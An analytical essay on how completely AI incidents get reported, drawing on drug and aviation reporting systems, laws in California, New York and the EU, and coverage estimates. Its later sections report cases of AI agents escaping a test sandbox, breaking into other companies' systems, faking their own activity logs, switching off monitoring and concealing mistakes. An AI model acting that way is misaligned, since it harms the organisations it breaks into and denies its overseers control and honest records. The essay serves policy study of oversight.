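| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction (80 patients) | 47.5% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre (81 patients) | 71.6% |

The Canadian figure covers a whole country over six years, while the Australian one comes from a single centre, where specialists may have been unusually careful about reporting. All these percentages would be lower if they included reactions that even the researchers missed.

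Some drug reactions go unreported because their cause is uncertain. A rash that appears after a patient starts a new drug may have nothing to do with the drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals, of whom 55 had never reported a reaction. Of those 55, 43 said they would have reported a suspected reaction if they had ever noticed one. Some may have had few patients at risk, but others probably saw reactions without recognising them. Among the 77 who had reported at least once, about half admitted that they had not always reported the reactions they suspected.

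Practical obstacles and fear also reduce reporting. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction, and that some were afraid to. In the sum from the first section, a doctor who reports gives up time (c) and may invite questions about the prescription (L), while the benefit goes to future patients.

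AI developers have the same problem more acutely, because a developer that reports an incident with its own model is partly reporting on itself, whereas a doctor who reports a drug reaction seldom made the drug. However, a developer can keep complete logs of what its model did, which makes the cause of an incident easier to establish than the cause of a patient's rash.

### How aviation protects people who report

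Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is meant to remove the fear of blame. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration is responsible for punishing pilots. NASA removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

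A pilot therefore loses little by filing a report, and gains protection in case somebody else noticed the mistake. Even so, coverage can't be calculated from the number of reports, because nobody knows how many mistakes pilots don't report.

Confidentiality would protect frontier AI developers less well than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular error, but if a report describes a very capable unreleased model, readers could guess the developer from five or six candidates. Protection from penalties would work better for AI than confidentiality, though a government would have to decide whether a reckless company deserved it.

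### Two databases that rely on the news

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The OECD compiles a second collection by automatically searching the news and grouping articles about the same event. Matching the two lists would give a dual-record estimate of total incidents, but it would be far too low because both lists depend on the news.

No published count of the overlap seems to exist, so the figures below are invented. Suppose there are 10,000 incidents in a year and the press covers 1,000 of them.

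| | Covered by the press | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| In database A | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| In database B | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| In both | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The formula from the first section gives

N = 500 × 600 / 300 = 1,000

Database A would appear to cover 50% of incidents when it really covers 5%, because the formula has correctly estimated the number of incidents in the news rather than the total number. If both databases also favoured the most famous stories, they might share 400 entries instead of 300. The estimated total would then fall to 750, and A's apparent coverage would rise to 67%.

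A better second list would come from a source other than the news, such as complaints to a consumer agency. Suppose the agency had 200 complaints about AI incidents, and ten of them were also among the 500 incidents in database A. The estimate would be 500 × 200 / 10, or 10,000, which is correct. But with only ten matches, the standard error is about 3,000, and the method would still require the two lists to be independent.

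### What developers must report by law

Compulsory reporting could reveal incidents that journalists never hear about, but the American laws define an incident very narrowly. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the frontier law described in the previous section, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
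- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the first three categories require actual harm. They argue that if only disasters are reportable, the government will learn little it would not have learned anyway. The criticism is fair, although a report could still reveal that AI had caused a disaster whose origin was unclear.

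The law also leaves out most of the harms recorded in the public databases. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes disinformation and discrimination. The law applies to very few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same four categories. New York's original bill was broader. An official working for the bill's author told San Francisco Public Press that it could cover events that had not yet led to harm, if they were evidence of increased risk.

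The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office (Article 55), and providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities (Article 73). A serious incident leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death or case of unlawful discrimination can therefore qualify.

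| | In force | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| EU, models with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay |
| EU, high-risk systems | In practice December 2027, when the rules for the listed areas begin | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure |

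California and New York both require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's definition of when the reporting period starts, described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, makes it harder for developers to delay a report by putting off a decision about what happened. New York can also fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, three times California's limit.

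Filing a report takes little work. California asks for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report confidentially.

The public will see very little of what is reported. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. From January 1, 2027, California's office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, and New York's equivalent begins a year later. California's office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so a victim's report could go uncounted. An empty first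 summary would not necessarily mean that no incidents had occurred, and it would have a precedent in the state's first inventory of high-risk systems, which was also empty.

### The test cases of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. They were not supposed to have internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

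Other companies then disclosed similar cases. Anthropic described four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). CNN reported Meta's in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September.

| Event | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes a test and posts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI | July 20 |
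| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 16 and 21 |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems in four cases | Anthropic | July 30 to September 9 |
| A Meta model enters another company's systems | Meta | August |
| Google's models enter three companies' systems | Google confirmed it | September |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website in May | Reuters | Months later |

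When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face case in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their tests. KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose, and within two months Meta and Google turned out to have cases to disclose too.

California's reporting duty produced none of these disclosures. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The news site also reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases. Google's case presumably falls outside the law for the same reason, unless someone was hurt. New York's law, which was not yet in force, uses the same definition.

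Snow's conclusion about Hugging Face is less certain than it sounds. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of that category's conditions.

The first is deception of the developer. In July, they noted that public reports did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published more evidence on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at monitoring. Snow had testified before the report came out.

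The second condition concerns the evaluation. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena seem right that the exclusion probably does not apply, though KQED says the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

That leaves the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk, which they consider the hardest to meet. The break-in did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. One could reply that models able to coordinate an attack and conceal it make a disaster more likely, but the law sets no threshold for "materially". The case belongs to the scope gap if Snow is right. Otherwise it belongs to the recognition gap, because both the developer and the regulator failed to recognise it.

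The EU's definition might cover the break-in, because the models got access to some private data and data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. But it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model still being tested, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office.

Even a clear duty might not have produced a prompt report. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May but limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the problem. California's 15 days would have run out long before July 21 if "discovery" means the first warning signs, but the company was on time if it means the day OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

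### What only the developer knows

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for login details they were not supposed to have, or uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI says in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it observed the behaviour in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest case to October, so some of the delay may have come before anyone at OpenAI noticed. The company now promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, have no fixed deadline.

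Another disclosure fits California's fourth category better than the Hugging Face case does. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary use, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone and whether catastrophic risk had increased. Because reports to the state are secret, the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

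California sued OpenAI on November 16 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

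If the figure of 80 is right, the public had learned of roughly 4% to 11% of the incidents. The six cases from September, the GitHub post, the Hugging Face break-in and the German website make nine, or 11%. Several of the six may not count as losses of control, and leaving out all six gives 4%. Both shares would be lower if the true total is well above 80, and neither accounts for incidents that OpenAI itself missed. Both are close to the drug studies' median of 6%, though that may be a coincidence.

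### Estimating coverage

The estimates below are judgements about a compulsory government register a few years from now, in a place with laws like California's or the EU's. They divide incidents into four groups:

- *Severe public events* are deaths, serious injuries, large losses and break-ins that outsiders already know about.
- *Severe hidden events* are just as serious, but only the developer knows that its AI was responsible.
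- *Near misses* are cases in which a model evades its controls without harming anyone outside the company.
- *Diffuse harm* is spread over many users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot or unfair scores from a hiring tool.

The drug studies measure recognition and filing together, so the table combines those two links of the coverage chain. Each cell gives a low, central and high value.

| Group | Within scope | Recognised and filed |
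|---|---|---|
| Severe public events | 10%, 50%, 90% | 48%, 72%, 94% |
| Severe hidden events | 5%, 30%, 80% | 15%, 41%, 70% |
| Near misses | 2%, 10%, 60% | 4%, 11%, 41% |
| Diffuse harm | 2%, 12%, 34% | 2%, 6%, 18% |

The scope values for severe public events are not based on any measurement. The low value fits California's definition, which seems to exclude every break-in disclosed in the summer, and the high value fits the EU's definition with break-ins added. Severe hidden events have the same scope values as internal models in the previous section. For near misses, the low and central values reflect how little California's fourth category covers, and the high value fits a law like New York's original bill. For diffuse harm, the values are the shares of business uses that a law on high-risk AI would cover.

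The reporting values for severe public events come from the hospital figures for anaphylaxis and severe skin reactions, and from the registration rate for British commercial trials. For severe hidden events, the low value is the median for specific serious drug reactions. The other two values are the shares of American trial results posted on time and posted at all. These two may be too high, because a sponsor knows it ran a trial, while a developer may not recognise an incident.

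For near misses, the low and central values come from OpenAI's 80 cases, and the high value comes from trial results posted on time. OpenAI disclosed its cases voluntarily, so a legal duty might lead to more disclosure, but few companies have been under as much pressure to be open. The values for diffuse harm are the median and middle range from the 2006 drug review.

| Group | Low coverage | Central coverage | High coverage |
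|---|---|---|---|
| Severe public events | 5% | 36% | 85% |
| Severe hidden events | 1% | 12% | 56% |
| Near misses | 0.1% | 1% | 25% |
| Diffuse harm | 0.04% | 0.7% | 6% |

A single coverage figure for all incidents would depend almost entirely on how many small harms are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's 10,000 incidents include 20 severe public events, 30 severe hidden ones, 950 near misses and 9,000 cases of diffuse harm. Under the central estimates, the register would contain 86 of the 10,000 incidents, or less than 1%, but 11 of the 50 severe events, or 22%. Coverage weighted by severity is more useful here, but it needs an agreed severity scale, which incident researchers do not have.

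The register would also have its best coverage of severe public events, where it is least needed. The news already covers most of these, at least in rich English-speaking countries, so a report would mainly add technical detail. If a severe event is hidden from the public, the register may be the only place it is reported.

### Widening the definition

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend its law to models that are still being trained or tested. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover a case like that of Hugging Face, whose chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. It would not cover a model that deceives its developer without threatening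 anyone else.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures, even if no one was harmed. They argue that a legal duty to report should not depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, such as intent to deceive. To limit the burden, companies could send a short notice first and details later, and group less urgent cases into periodic reports.

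The main objection is cost. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, says that stricter rules could protect large developers from smaller rivals, who would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. This is a stronger argument against compulsory monitoring than against reporting, since a report of four short items costs very little. But the two are hard to separate, because without a duty to monitor, a company that must report only what it notices has a reason not to look.

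### Getting reports from other people

Many people can know about an incident inside a company, and only one of them has to report it. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

In practice the chances are not independent, because the same fear of dismissal can silence everyone. California bars developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York's law has no such protection. Even in California, an employee who reported a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not be protected, because the state says the company did not have to report it. A broader definition of an incident would therefore help whistleblowers too.

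Victims are another source of reports, and they have much less reason than developers to keep quiet. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI did. But a victim may not know that the attacker was an AI system, let alone whose. Hugging Face knew on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the public learned the developer's name only on July 21. A victim's report should therefore prompt the registrar to ask developers whether the model was theirs, just as a cloud company's report of a large training run should. Victims' reports would help little with diffuse harm, because a rejected job applicant, for example, rarely knows that a tool made a mistake.

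*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries. It discusses how to combine compulsory reports above a threshold with voluntary channels, and whether a regulator or some other agency should receive the reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a similar mixture of compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports.

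A hybrid system suits the four groups well. Compulsory reports fit severe events, which are few and can be defined by law. A confidential channel like NASA's, run by a body that cannot impose fines, fits near misses. Citizens' reports are the only realistic source for most diffuse harm, though the drug studies suggest they would still miss nearly all of it.

The table shows how two changes might affect the central estimates, using assumed effects for both. The first widens the law to cover 90% of severe hidden events and 60% of near misses. The second uses reports from whistleblowers and victims, along with protection from penalties, to raise reporting to the high values above, 70% and 41%.

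| Change | Severe hidden events | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 1% |
| Wider definition | 37% | 7% |
| Better reporting | 21% | 4% |
| Both | 63% | 25% |

Widening the definition increases coverage more than better reporting does, and doing both increases it much more than either alone. But a company that discloses more also gives prosecutors and plaintiffs more to use against it. Arnold and Llerena warn that, while reporting is voluntary, open companies will face more scrutiny than secretive ones. California's suit shows how this can happen, but it also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Other developers could therefore conclude either that they should disclose less or that they should answer the state's questions.

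### Measuring what is missing

A register of incidents also needs a way to find out what it has missed. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have access to staff and complete transcripts, and to be able to search training data automatically for similar incidents. Such a search would be equivalent to monitoring patients for side effects. Investigators could compare the incidents it found with those that employees had reported, and calculate a dual-record estimate of the company's total incidents.

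The two lists would be more independent than two databases built from the news, but both would tend to miss incidents in which a model hid its actions well. The estimate would therefore still be too low, and probably by more as models get better at hiding their actions. Reports from victims would help to correct it, because a model that fakes its own logs cannot as easily alter the logs of a company it has broken into.
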